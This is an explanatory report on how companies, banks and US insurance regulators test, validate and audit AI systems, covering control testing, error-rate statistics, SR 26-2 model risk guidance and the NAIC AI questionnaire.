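# How corporate compliance teams use AI evaluations and audits

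## How companies check their controls, and what AI testing adds

Corporate compliance is the work of making sure a company follows the law, its contracts and its own rules, and can show that it did. Large companies employ specialist teams to write policies, train staff, check suppliers, investigate complaints and keep records that a regulator, court, customer or insurer may want to see. Companies now use artificial intelligence to answer customers, screen job applicants, price insurance and write software, so their compliance teams have to account for systems that behave less predictably than older software. To do this, they fit methods from AI research into checking routines that accountants, bankers and auditors developed over decades.

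Compliance teams have mostly borrowed AI evaluation, which is a structured test of how an AI system behaves, with stated inputs, a scoring method and a result. An AI audit is broader. It examines the system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. A company's ability to do either depends a good deal on its place in the supply chain. The developer trains a model, the vendor sells a product containing it, and the deployer uses that product in its business. One company can be all three, but many are only deployers, which have the least to examine.

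### Who checks whom

When a retailer puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds, the customer service department owns the risk that the chatbot will misstate the refund terms, because the head of that department chose it and gets the savings from it. The compliance and risk functions set the rules, such as requiring that every customer-facing chatbot be tested before it goes live, and challenge the department's account of how well it is doing. Internal audit checks both the department and these functions, and reports to the board's audit committee so that the managers it examines cannot edit the findings. Internal auditors call this arrangement the three lines.

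A control is a rule, step or technical safeguard meant to prevent, detect or correct a specific risk. Suppose the retailer requires the chatbot to hand every refund dispute above £100 to a human. Auditors check the control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if everyone followed it. If the chatbot cannot tell a dispute from a question, the control will fail even if staff follow it carefully. Auditors also check its operating effectiveness, which is whether it did work over a period. For example, an auditor might pull 40 such disputes from the January to June logs and count how many reached a person.

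Evidence about a control varies in strength. The weakest is a manager's assurance that the control works. A written procedure is slightly stronger, a log from the live system is stronger still, and the strongest is the auditor repeating the check and getting the same result. Each piece of evidence has a scope, which is the exact system, version, uses, data and period that it covers.

Several kinds of outside or independent check rest on such evidence, and their names are often confused. In validation, people independent of the developers check that a model is sound and fit for its intended use; banks have the most developed form of this. In an attestation, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's claims about its controls, as in the SOC 2 reports that software vendors give customers. In certification, an outside body issues a certificate that a system or organisation met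 a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI. "Audit" is used more loosely. EY's *AI assessments*, a paper the accounting firm produced with two international accountancy bodies, notes that policy texts use "audit", "assurance" and "certification" interchangeably, and that some people call any third-party evaluation an audit, including investigative journalism.

A validator would test whether the refund chatbot gives the right terms. An accountant might report on whether the vendor controlled access to the chat logs, and a certifier might report on whether the company has a working process for managing AI. The accountant and the certifier could both do their work without asking the chatbot any questions. All three aim to provide assurance, which means giving someone who relies on a claim justified confidence in it by having a person other than the claimant examine the evidence.

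### What prosecutors ask

The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives an unusually full list of the questions prosecutors ask about a company's compliance programme when they investigate it for a crime. The programme's quality helps them decide whether to charge the company, how large a penalty to seek and whether to impose reporting duties or an outside monitor. The list is organised around three questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and with enough resources, and whether it works in practice. The department describes the list as neither a checklist nor a formula, but law firms still base advice on it. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026), for example, derives from it a programme of AI inventories, regular testing, monitoring of outputs and audit trails.

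A written policy answers only part of the first question. The department tells prosecutors to distinguish a "paper program" from one that a company staffs, reviews and revises, and many of its detailed questions are about what the company did after it set up a control. Does the company have the right to audit its third parties' books, and has it ever used that right? When it tests a control, who receives the result and who tracks the action items? Had an earlier audit report already identified the control that failed, and if so, why did the company miss that chance to catch the problem?

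That last question should worry anyone who commissions AI tests and then files the results without acting on them. If a retailer tests its chatbot, finds that it gives wrong refund terms and does nothing, it has created evidence against itself. Under the guidance, misconduct does not by itself prove that a programme was ineffective, and prosecutors are to treat a programme that caught the problem in time for the company to fix and report it as a strong sign that it was working.

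In September 2024 the department added questions about AI. Some concern risk assessment: how the company judges AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, what keeps the system to its intended purposes, what baseline of human decision-making the company measures it against, and how the company enforces accountability. Prosecutors may also ask whether the company monitors and tests its AI to see that it works as intended, how quickly it can detect and correct a decision that conflicts with its values, and how it measures the accuracy, precision or recall of its data analytics models. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved flagging, and recall is the share of items deserving a flag that the model flagged. A company can't answer questions about how its AI performs in practice from a policy document. It also can't avoid them by calling a tool unsophisticated because, as Blikshteyn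 and colleagues point out, the definition of AI that the department adopted excludes no system for being too simple.

The 2024 questions were still in effect on 2 March 2026, when that article appeared. Eight days later the department announced a separate corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal cases. Debevoise's briefing *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says that companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much smaller penalties under the policy. A more relevant change came on 3 December 2026, when the Department of Justice (2026) and its Super Intelligence Task Force announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "SI". Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) explains "SI" as the department's term for advanced AI.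 Companies that built their programmes around the 2024 questions can now check them against this guidance too.

### What the tests measure

EY sorts AI assessments by whether they examine governance, check conformity with a law or standard, or measure performance. Evaluations, as AI researchers use the term, are performance assessments. Compliance teams mostly encounter four kinds of evaluation.

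In an accuracy test, testers write questions whose answers they know, put them to the system and count the errors. Much of the work goes into deciding what counts as an error. For example, if the terms allow 30 days and the chatbot tells a customer "about a month", testers have to decide whether to mark that as correct. When there are thousands of answers, testers often use a second AI model to mark them, and somebody then has to compare a sample of its marks with a human's.

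One way to measure bias is to compare results across groups of people. If a screening tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. Another way is to change only one detail, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the output changes. Both methods measure the size of a gap, but that measurement alone is rarely enough to determine whether the gap is unlawful.

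In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail or break its rules. They might persuade the chatbot to promise a refund that the terms rule out, or to reveal another customer's order. Red teaming produces a list of weaknesses, but the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Attackers choose inputs that they think might work, so five successes in 50 attempts do not mean that a tenth of ordinary conversations go wrong.

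After launch, staff monitor the system by reading a sample of live conversations, counting complaints and reversed decisions, and watching for drift, a gradual change in the system's results or in what people ask of it. Monitoring shows how the system handles real customers and their questions, which no test set quite reproduces. Its drawback is that the company usually finds a failure only after a customer has encountered it.

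In audit terms, tests before launch are mainly evidence about a control's design. They cannot show whether the control operates effectively over the following year, so a company that has only a launch test has roughly half the evidence an auditor would want for any other control.

### Why AI strains ordinary control testing

To check whether a second manager approves large payments, an auditor might take 25 such payments from the year and look for the manager's signature on each. If software enforces the rule, the auditor only has to test the rule once and confirm that nobody changed the program without authorization, because the same program will handle the same payment the same way every time.

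Generative AI undermines that reasoning in several ways. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. If the chatbot gets a particular question wrong one time in ten, a single test will miss the error nine times out of ten. A tester must ask the question 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded, and customers can word it in countless ways.

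Test results can also go out of date. The vendor may update its product, or the developer behind the vendor may replace the model, and the deployer may learn of the change from its own customers. In *Third‑Party AI Governance*, Petre lists what a buyer should demand in each tender and renewal: access to the vendor's bias, robustness and red-team results, points at which a human can stop the system, a rollback plan, version pinning (the right to stay on a fixed version) and notice periods. Petre is head of marketing at Ethisphere, which sells benchmarking to compliance departments, but the list is sensible. A buyer too small to win such terms can still run the same short set of questions every week and investigate when the results change.

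Petre's first item, seeing what the vendor tested, is often the hardest to get. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) attribute the difficulty of auditing AI to the opacity of large models, developers who treat documentation as optional, and a lack of standard audit tools and metrics. Most deployers can see little beyond the system's inputs and outputs. By testing with their own cases, they can learn a lot about how the system performs in their own use, but not why it fails or whether the next version will fail on the same cases.

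Internal audits also have a credibility problem. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard them as independent, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and seldom publish the findings. This makes the paper trail more important.

### One failure, from discovery to signature

A mitigation record lists, with dates, a failure found in testing, its fix, the retest, the owner and the decision to accept any remaining risk. Here is an invented example for the refund chatbot.

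| Date | Entry | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Version 3.1 gives wrong refund terms in 12 of 400 test questions (3.0%) | Test team |
| 6 May | Cause: nine errors come from an outdated policy page, three from applying the 30-day rule to sale items | Product engineer |
| 11 May | Fix: old page deleted; fixed wording for all sale-item questions; new version is 3.2 | Product engineer |
| 14 May | Retest of version 3.2: the 12 failed questions all pass; 2 errors in 400 new questions (0.5%) | Tester outside the product team |
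| 18 May | Challenge: compliance requires a monthly check of 200 live answers, and the company will honour any wrong terms given | Compliance officer |
| 20 May | Remaining risk accepted until 20 November or the next model change, whichever comes first | Head of customer service (signature) |

The retest uses new questions because engineers who have seen the old ones can correct the 12 wrong answers without fixing the fault that caused them. Rerunning those 12 questions is still a useful check that the fix corrected them, but the new error rate excludes those results.

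The improvement is very probably real. If the two versions were equally good, a split as lopsided as 12 and 2 would occur only about one time in 80. Version 3.2's error rate is less certain. Two errors in 400 is 0.5%, but the 95% interval runs from just under 0.1% to about 1.8%. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the chatbot answers 10,000 refund questions a month, it would misinform 50 customers at the central estimate and about 180 at the top of the interval, and whoever signs off should consider the higher figure too.

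That exposure is the residual risk, which is what remains after the company has applied its controls. The head of customer service signs for it because that department is responsible for it. A compliance officer who signed instead would be approving a decision that compliance exists to challenge. The signature also means more if the company wrote down beforehand how much risk it would tolerate, and the prosecutors' question about a human baseline helps it decide. An upper limit of 1.8% looks tolerable if the retailer's own staff misstate the terms in 2% of calls, but not if they do so in 0.2%.

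The monthly check also needs a rule for when its results require action. For example, the company could reopen the record whenever four or more of the 200 answers are wrong. At an error rate of 0.5%, that would happen by chance in about one month in 50. If the chatbot returned to its old error rate of 3%, it would happen in about 85% of months. The rule would therefore cause few false alarms and probably catch a relapse within a month or two, but it would take much longer to detect a rise from 0.5% to 1%.

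Now suppose the retest had produced no errors at all. It is tempting to write "0%" in the record, and that would be wrong. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Zero failures in 400 tests therefore leaves an upper bound of about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. To get the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests. (This is a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the kind quoted above for two errors, would be about 3.7/*n*.)

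The rule of three, as statisticians call it, assumes that the test questions resemble what customers ask. If 5% of customers write in Spanish and every test question was in English, 400 tests without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in Spanish. If the chatbot gets every Spanish conversation wrong, its overall failure rate could be as high as 5.7% despite a perfect test score.

It also assumes that the tests are independent, which is easily untrue of AI test sets. Teams often write 40 questions and then have a language model produce ten paraphrases of each. If the paraphrases of each question all pass or fail together, the company has in effect run only 40 tests, and the bound is 7.5%. For cases in between, the usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of related questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results.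 With ten to a group and a correlation of 0.5, 400 questions count as about 73 independent ones, and the bound is about 4%. A run without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the tester has to justify a value from the way the team wrote the questions. If the record gives only "400 tests, no failures", a reader can't tell whether the bound is 0.75% or 7.5%.

### How many companies do this

Good figures are scarce, and most come from firms that sell compliance services. Ethisphere's *New Report Reveals 85% of Ethics & Compliance Teams Are Exposed* (September 2025), based on a study with SpeakUp, reports that 84% of ethics and compliance teams own the management of third-party risk, 15% of companies put AI safeguards in their code of conduct for third parties, and 14% have audited at least half of their vendors. The 85% in the title is evidently the remainder after the 15%, so "exposed"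 means only that a company's third-party code of conduct lacks AI safeguards. The 14% refers to vendor audits, and the report doesn't specify whether those audits covered the vendors' AI.

The announcement gives no sample size. The 15% figure most likely comes from the 136 companies behind Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025), all of them honorees on Ethisphere's own list of the World's Most Ethical Companies. *An Open Letter to the New Chief AI Officer* (Petre, 2026) presents the figure alongside the 2026 result for the same list, which supports this reading. If so, these companies have unusually well-developed programmes, and the ordinary firm probably does worse.

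In the 2026 results for that group, the share with an AI provision in the third-party code rose to 24%, and 51% now treat AI as a risk in third-party due diligence, compared with 35% in an earlier Ethisphere survey. Petre observes that 86% reserve a right to audit in that same code, so most of these companies could audit a supplier's use of AI but have no written AI standard in the code to audit it against. Internally, 42% had run a stand-alone audit of responsible AI use in the previous 24 months. That was the lowest figure for any part of the compliance programme; 82% had audited third-party risk management and 79% had audited gifts and entertainment.

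Ethisphere's *The Cobbler’s Children* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of ethics and compliance leaders at 134 organisations, nearly nine in ten of them with revenue above $1 billion. Ethisphere ran the survey with Ethena, which sells AI compliance software. Of the 117 respondents who answered the question on safeguards, 85.5% had a written AI policy and 31.6% had any monitoring or audit of how people use AI tools. The open letter gives these figures as nearly 75% and 28% because it divides by all 134, counting everyone who skipped the question as a no. On either basis, more than two and a half times as many organisations had a written policy as had any monitoring or audit.

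Other surveys have more encouraging or more alarming results, largely because their questions were different. In a survey of over 400 risk and audit professionals in four countries by the audit-software company AuditBoard, two-thirds said their organisations formally assess the AI-specific risks of third-party models or vendors, the AI Data & Analytics Network reports, but such an assessment can be a questionnaire that the vendor fills in. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders in early 2026. Business Wire carried its finding that 78% lacked "full confidence" of passing an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, though that 78% would include people who were fairly confident.

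The Ethisphere questions are similarly loose. An audit of responsible AI use may be a review of policies and approvals, and monitoring of tool usage may be a log of which employees opened which program. A company could truthfully answer yes to both questions without ever measuring how often its AI tools give wrong answers.

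## How banks validate models, and why generative AI was left out

Since 2011, US supervisors have expected banks to compare their models' predictions with what later happened, and to have people who didn't build the models make the comparison.

The expectation that banks validate their models comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. It was issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Both had written about validation before, but the 2011 guidance also covered how banks develop, use and govern models. It addressed model risk, the harm that follows when a bank acts on a model that is wrong or uses a sound model for the wrong job. Guidance is not law, but examiners worked from it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it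 in 2017. The OCC (2025) later told small community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which suggests that some had read it that way.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the old title and most of the old method. It is much shorter and less demanding, and it does not cover generative AI.

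### One credit model, step by step

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model that estimates how likely a personal-loan applicant is to default within a year. The model uses income, existing debt, missed payments and time in the current job, and sorts applicants into bands from A (safest) to D. The bank declines anyone riskier than D.

Work starts with the inventory, the bank's list of the models it uses or is developing. The agencies want it detailed enough for a reader to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. The entry for the loan model would give its owner, version, intended use, data sources and known limits. It would also note that the bank's loss forecasts use the model's scores, because an error in the scores would damage both the lending and the forecasts.

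Next the bank judges the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on its output) and purpose (what it is for). About $300 million of lending a year depends on this model, which also helps the bank manage its credit risk, so it ranks high on both. A model that predicts how many people will visit a branch would rank low, and the bank would need to do little more than list it and watch for new uses that would make it material.

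The validators then examine conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions suit the job. They find that the developers used loans from a period of low unemployment, so the data hold few examples of risky borrowers under strain. The data also include only people the bank accepted, and nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The validators run a sensitivity analysis, changing an applicant's income by $100 to see whether the predicted risk jumps, which would suggest an unstable model. They also compare the scores with a credit bureau's. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should bar a model with significant deficiencies or allow it only under tight constraints. Here the validators approve the model on condition that the bank caps its band D lending until it has a year of results.

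Banks can use those results for an outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model is right to predict a default rate of *p* for *n* loans, the number of defaults should fall within *np* ± 1.96√(*np*(1 − *p*)) about 95% of the time.

| Band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | 95% range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 81–119 | 92 |
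| B | 6,000 | 3% | 180 | 155–205 | 188 |
| C | 3,000 | 6% | 180 | 155–205 | 231 |
| D | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 100–140 | 171 |

The model still ranks borrowers correctly, with the actual default rate rising from 0.9% in band A to 17.1% in band D, so it would pass a test that checked only ranking. But it badly underestimates risk in bands C and D, so the bank has charged those borrowers too little interest to cover its losses. The 2011 guidance recommends a range of tests because a test that is good at checking rank order may be poor at checking absolute accuracy.

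The validators still have to decide whether the model is flawed or the year was unusually bad. The formula assumes that borrowers default independently, and in a recession they don't, so a sound model can miss its ranges in a bad year. However, a bad year would probably have raised defaults in bands A and B too, and those came in close to the prediction, which suggests that the gap in the development data is the cause. The bank can raise the predicted risk for C and D by hand, which bankers call an overlay, while the developers rework the model. Before switching to the new version, the bank should run it alongside the old one and compare both with real outcomes.

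Waiting a year to find a problem is too slow, so ongoing monitoring uses earlier signals, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. Monitoring also tracks changes in who is borrowing. Many lenders use the population stability index, which calculates (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) for each band and sums the results. A common rule is to investigate at 0.1. Suppose band A's share of new loans falls from 50% to 42%, while C's rises from 15% to 19% and D's from 5% to 9%. The index is only 0.05, so a bank that watched only the index would not investigate. Yet at the default rates the bank has just observed, overall defaults would rise from 3.4% of loans to 4.3%, an increase of more than a quarter.

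Overrides can also reveal a model's flaws. If loan officers regularly approve people whom the model would reject, and those people repay, the officers have information that the model lacks. Under the 2011 guidance, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, is often a sign that a model needs revision.

The agencies call the attitude behind all of this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get things changed. In their 2011 guidance, they said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Banks keep validation separate from the business because of incentives. A lending department that earns bonuses on volume is unlikely to complain about a model that approves too many people, and the agencies warned that model users rarely question results that favour them. Influence is harder to judge from an organisation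 chart. If the head of lending wants the band D cap lifted early and always wins that kind of argument, the bank's validators are not providing effective challenge. The agencies suggested looking for cases in which validation changed a model or its use.

Documentation lets someone who wasn't part of the argument check what happened. The bank needs dated records of the warning about the data, the cap, the poor results, the overlay and the rebuilt model, much like the mitigation record for the refund chatbot.

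Internal audit, the third line, reads that trail but generally does not repeat the validation. An auditor might pick 20 models from the inventory, check that validators followed the bank's policy and that owners dealt with the findings, and then search the lending systems for models missing from the inventory.

### When the vendor keeps the code

Many banks buy their credit scores from vendors. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology as proprietary, but they hold that the same principles apply to these products as to models a bank builds itself. They consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the product's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance, monitor it, analyse its outcomes, and justify any adjustments made for its own business. The bank's own staff or an outside firm can do the validation.

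Vendor models are hard to validate when the validator can't see inside them. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models*, a practitioner's guide, lists the usual obstacles: validators cannot interview the developer or read the code, the documentation is inadequate, the developmental evidence is missing, and the effect of custom settings is unclear. It also quotes the 2011 guidance, which allows that the process for vendor products "may be somewhat modified".

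To fill in the table above, a bank needs only scores and results, so it can ask the vendor to score several thousand past borrowers, using the information available when they applied, and compare the scores with what happened. It can also run sensitivity tests by changing the inputs. But it has to take the vendor's word on conceptual soundness. If the vendor had also built its score on years of low unemployment, the bank might not find out, and its own borrowers' history would not reveal the weakness if that history came from the same good years. The bank can demand a summary of the development data before it signs, or limit how much lending depends on the score.

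The agencies are also revising their broader guidance on suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows they were still collecting comments in mid-November.

### What changed in April 2026

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or have moved beyond traditional community banking.

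The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. The 2011 guidance defined it as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Now the method must be "complex", and the agencies exclude simple arithmetic of the kind a spreadsheet might contain, as well as rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The 2011 guidance had singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk.

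SR 26-2 relaxed two expectations about validation. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year and said validators should generally have no part in developing or using the model. Under SR 26-2, the timing depends on the model, and the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on the validators' position in the organisation. Effective challenge still requires "sufficient independence", but a bank has more freedom to decide what is sufficient.

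The biggest change may be that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act when poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices. So if the bank in the example never compared its predictions with defaults, an examiner could criticise it only by showing that the omission had led to something unsafe or illegal. This probably weakens validators inside banks too, because they can no longer win an argument by warning that the examiner will object. The disclaimer fits a wider policy of limiting supervisory criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to drop the recent limits, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing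 AI risks.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance.

The guidance mentions generative AI only in another footnote. The agencies call generative and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) "novel and rapidly evolving" and place both outside the guidance. Banks are to determine the controls for them through their own risk management. The guidance still covers other AI, so a neural network that predicts defaults gets the same treatment as an older statistical model.

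The exclusion changed less than it may seem, because a chatbot that produces only text was arguably never a "model" under SR 11-7, which required a quantitative output. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, did call for a rigorous control process for qualitative methods too. The boundary is awkward in systems that combine generative AI with conventional models. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes an income figure to the credit model, SR 26-2 covers only the credit model, but its validators would still have to check where the income figure came from.

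### The same steps applied to a language model

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. A bank might have a language model draft the rejection letters from the credit model's list of reasons. Thousands of differently worded letters would be acceptable, as long as they gave the right reasons.

The inventory, the documentation and internal audit's role apply almost unchanged. The inventory entry needs to be longer, because a new prompt, setting or model version can change the letters. Materiality applies in part. The system's purpose is clear, and the legal duty makes it important. Exposure is less clear, because portfolio size is a poor measure for a system that doesn't lend. A better measure would be the number of letters and how much a wrong one could harm the applicant.

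Conceptual soundness is much harder to establish. A validator can explain why heavy debt makes default more likely, but no one can give a comparable account of why a language model chose one phrase over another. Even for conventional models, validators may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others under SR 26-2 where examining the theory is impractical. For a language model bought from outside, they can at least examine the design around it. They can check whether the model receives only the facts it needs, whether other software compares the reasons in the finished letter with the credit model's list, and who sees the letter if they differ. They can also run sensitivity tests, such as changing the applicant's surname, which should not change the stated reasons.

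Outcomes analysis is harder for a letter, because no independent event, such as a borrower's default, shows whether the letter was right. Testers can partly address this by breaking each letter into items they can check, such as whether it includes every reason on the list and adds none. Companies, including some banks, have begun to test generative applications in roughly this way. One advantage over back-testing a credit model is that the results take days instead of a year.

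Whether a letter is clear or misleading remains a matter of judgement, so the bank has to check how consistently its reviewers judge letters before it can use their verdicts to assess the model. Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 letters and each rejects 20, but only 12 letters are on both reject lists. They agree on 184 letters, or 92%. Two people who each rejected a tenth of the letters at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Both reviewers would report a 10% failure rate, even though each passed 8 of the letters the other rejected. The bank should tighten its marking rules before it puts that 10% in a validation report.

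Banks can monitor generative AI much as they monitor other models, tracking staff edits instead of overrides. If staff rewrite 15% of the drafts, the bank has a running measure of quality and examples of drafts that needed changes. If they rewrite none, the drafts may all be excellent, or staff may have stopped reading them. The bank can find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue.

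Effective challenge can change the bank's decisions but has almost no effect on the underlying model. A validator with enough standing can get the prompt changed or the project stopped, but she can't make the developer retrain the model. She may also be one of the few people at the bank who understand the model well enough to challenge decisions about it.

### The argument over the exclusion

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that any fixed framework would quickly fall behind the technology, which is the best case for leaving generative AI out. According to the article, SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models at all, which SR 11-7 neglected. The decline letters lend this some support. If the agencies had extended the existing text to generative AI, validators would have had to assess the theory behind systems that nobody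 can fully explain, and some would surely have written up assessments without really assessing anything.

Critics object that bankers must now work out for themselves how to validate generative AI, especially agents (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). This may come to matter more, because the OCC thinks that banks may consider expanding generative and agentic AI into material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). Not all of the industry had asked for an exemption. Six months before SR 26-2, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the White House's science office that the existing principles should apply to banks' AI, but complained that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently.

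The critics have the stronger argument. Rapid change is a good reason to avoid detailed technical tests, but SR 11-7 consisted mostly of general principles and lasted fifteen years. It gave banks an agreed procedure for choosing and defending a threshold, without setting an error rate that a credit model had to beat. Much of that procedure would suit a language model.

Other bodies have partly filled the gap. The newsletter *AI Regulation Update 2026* (Abacus, 2026) describes a Treasury framework for AI in financial services, published in February, with 230 voluntary control objectives. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*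 (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have usable tools even without new rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

The most direct substitute came on 4 November 2026, when the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The OCC described the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. It suggests that banks may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. SR 26-2 would not cover either system.

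The OCC is cautious about validation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks some model risk principles may be instructive, and that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to systems whose answers vary or that a third party keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Prudent banks will probably do so anyway, because their examiners may refer to it.

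Formal guidance was supposed to start with a request for information, which the agencies promised in April to issue "in the near future". It would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. There was no sign of it by early December 2026, so its questions remain unknown. Meanwhile regulators have been questioning banks privately, in writing and in conversation, but have not yet been prescriptive, according to sources quoted in the Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In a similar request in 2021, announced in the CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views*, the agencies asked the public how financial institutions used and controlled AI, what they found difficult, and whether agency clarification would help.

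## What US insurance regulators ask insurers to show about their AI

State insurance regulators were already testing their AI questions on companies while the federal bank agencies were still preparing questions about generative AI. US states regulate insurance themselves and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules that each state may adopt, change or ignore. From March 2026, regulators in 12 states piloted a questionnaire about insurers' AI. It was called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until that summer, when it became the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

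The questionnaire builds on a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. By April 2026, about half of the states had adopted the bulletin in full or in part (Hilton, 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*). Connecticut was among the first to adopt it. Its version, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024), reminds insurers that decisions affecting customers must comply with the law even when AI makes or supports them. It also gives guidelines for governing AI that an insurer builds or buys, and lists the documents the state may request. Regulators call an insurer's controls and processes for using AI responsibly its "AIS Program".

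A state can ask the questions in a market conduct examination, which looks at how an insurer treats its customers, or in a financial examination, which looks at whether it can pay its claims. No regulator has to use the questions. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, described the tool as a way to understand what companies are doing and what controls they have, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*.

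### The four exhibits

Regulators put Version 5.0 out for comment in September. It appears in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the papers for a meeting on 31 August. It has four exhibits, and regulators can cut or change any of them.

In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses, and how many it added recently, in each of 12 areas of business, from marketing to reinsurance, and in any other relevant area. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those with a material financial impact, and divides each group into generative or agentic AI, generalized linear models (GLMs) and everything else. GLMs are the standard formulas for pricing insurance. One might estimate how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident.

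The counts are a poor measure of risk, since an insurer with 40 minor models may worry a regulator less than one with a single model that denies claims. The inventory that comes with the counts is more useful because it gives each model's purpose, its effect on consumers and finances, and its inherent risk (the risk before the insurer applies any controls). A regulator who finds little AI, or only low-risk AI, can end the inquiry there.

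Exhibit B covers governance and comes in two forms, a narrative and a checklist. In the narrative, the insurer provides its AIS Program and explains, for example, what it reports to its board, whether people independent of the developers validate its models, how it tests vendors' products, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system that affects customers. In the checklist, the insurer cites the document and page that cover each of 16 practices, including tracking complaints caused by AI. The checklist is quicker to fill in and easier to verify, but it mostly shows that a rule exists.

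Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's AI working group in August that better evidence would be an occasion when a person challenged an AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. He considers a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to a change. Insurers most consistently tell him that a human is in the loop, but mostly in conversation, and he has not seen much documentation.

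Regulators use Exhibit C to request details of high-risk models. Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, plus any that the regulator adds, and for each one the insurer reports how the model uses it and whether it came from the insurer or a named vendor. The types range from weather and past losses to criminal convictions, social media, voice analysis and ethnicity. Results can still differ by race when the ethnicity row is blank, because addresses, which have their own row, often correlate with race.

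### Exhibit C for a model bought from a vendor

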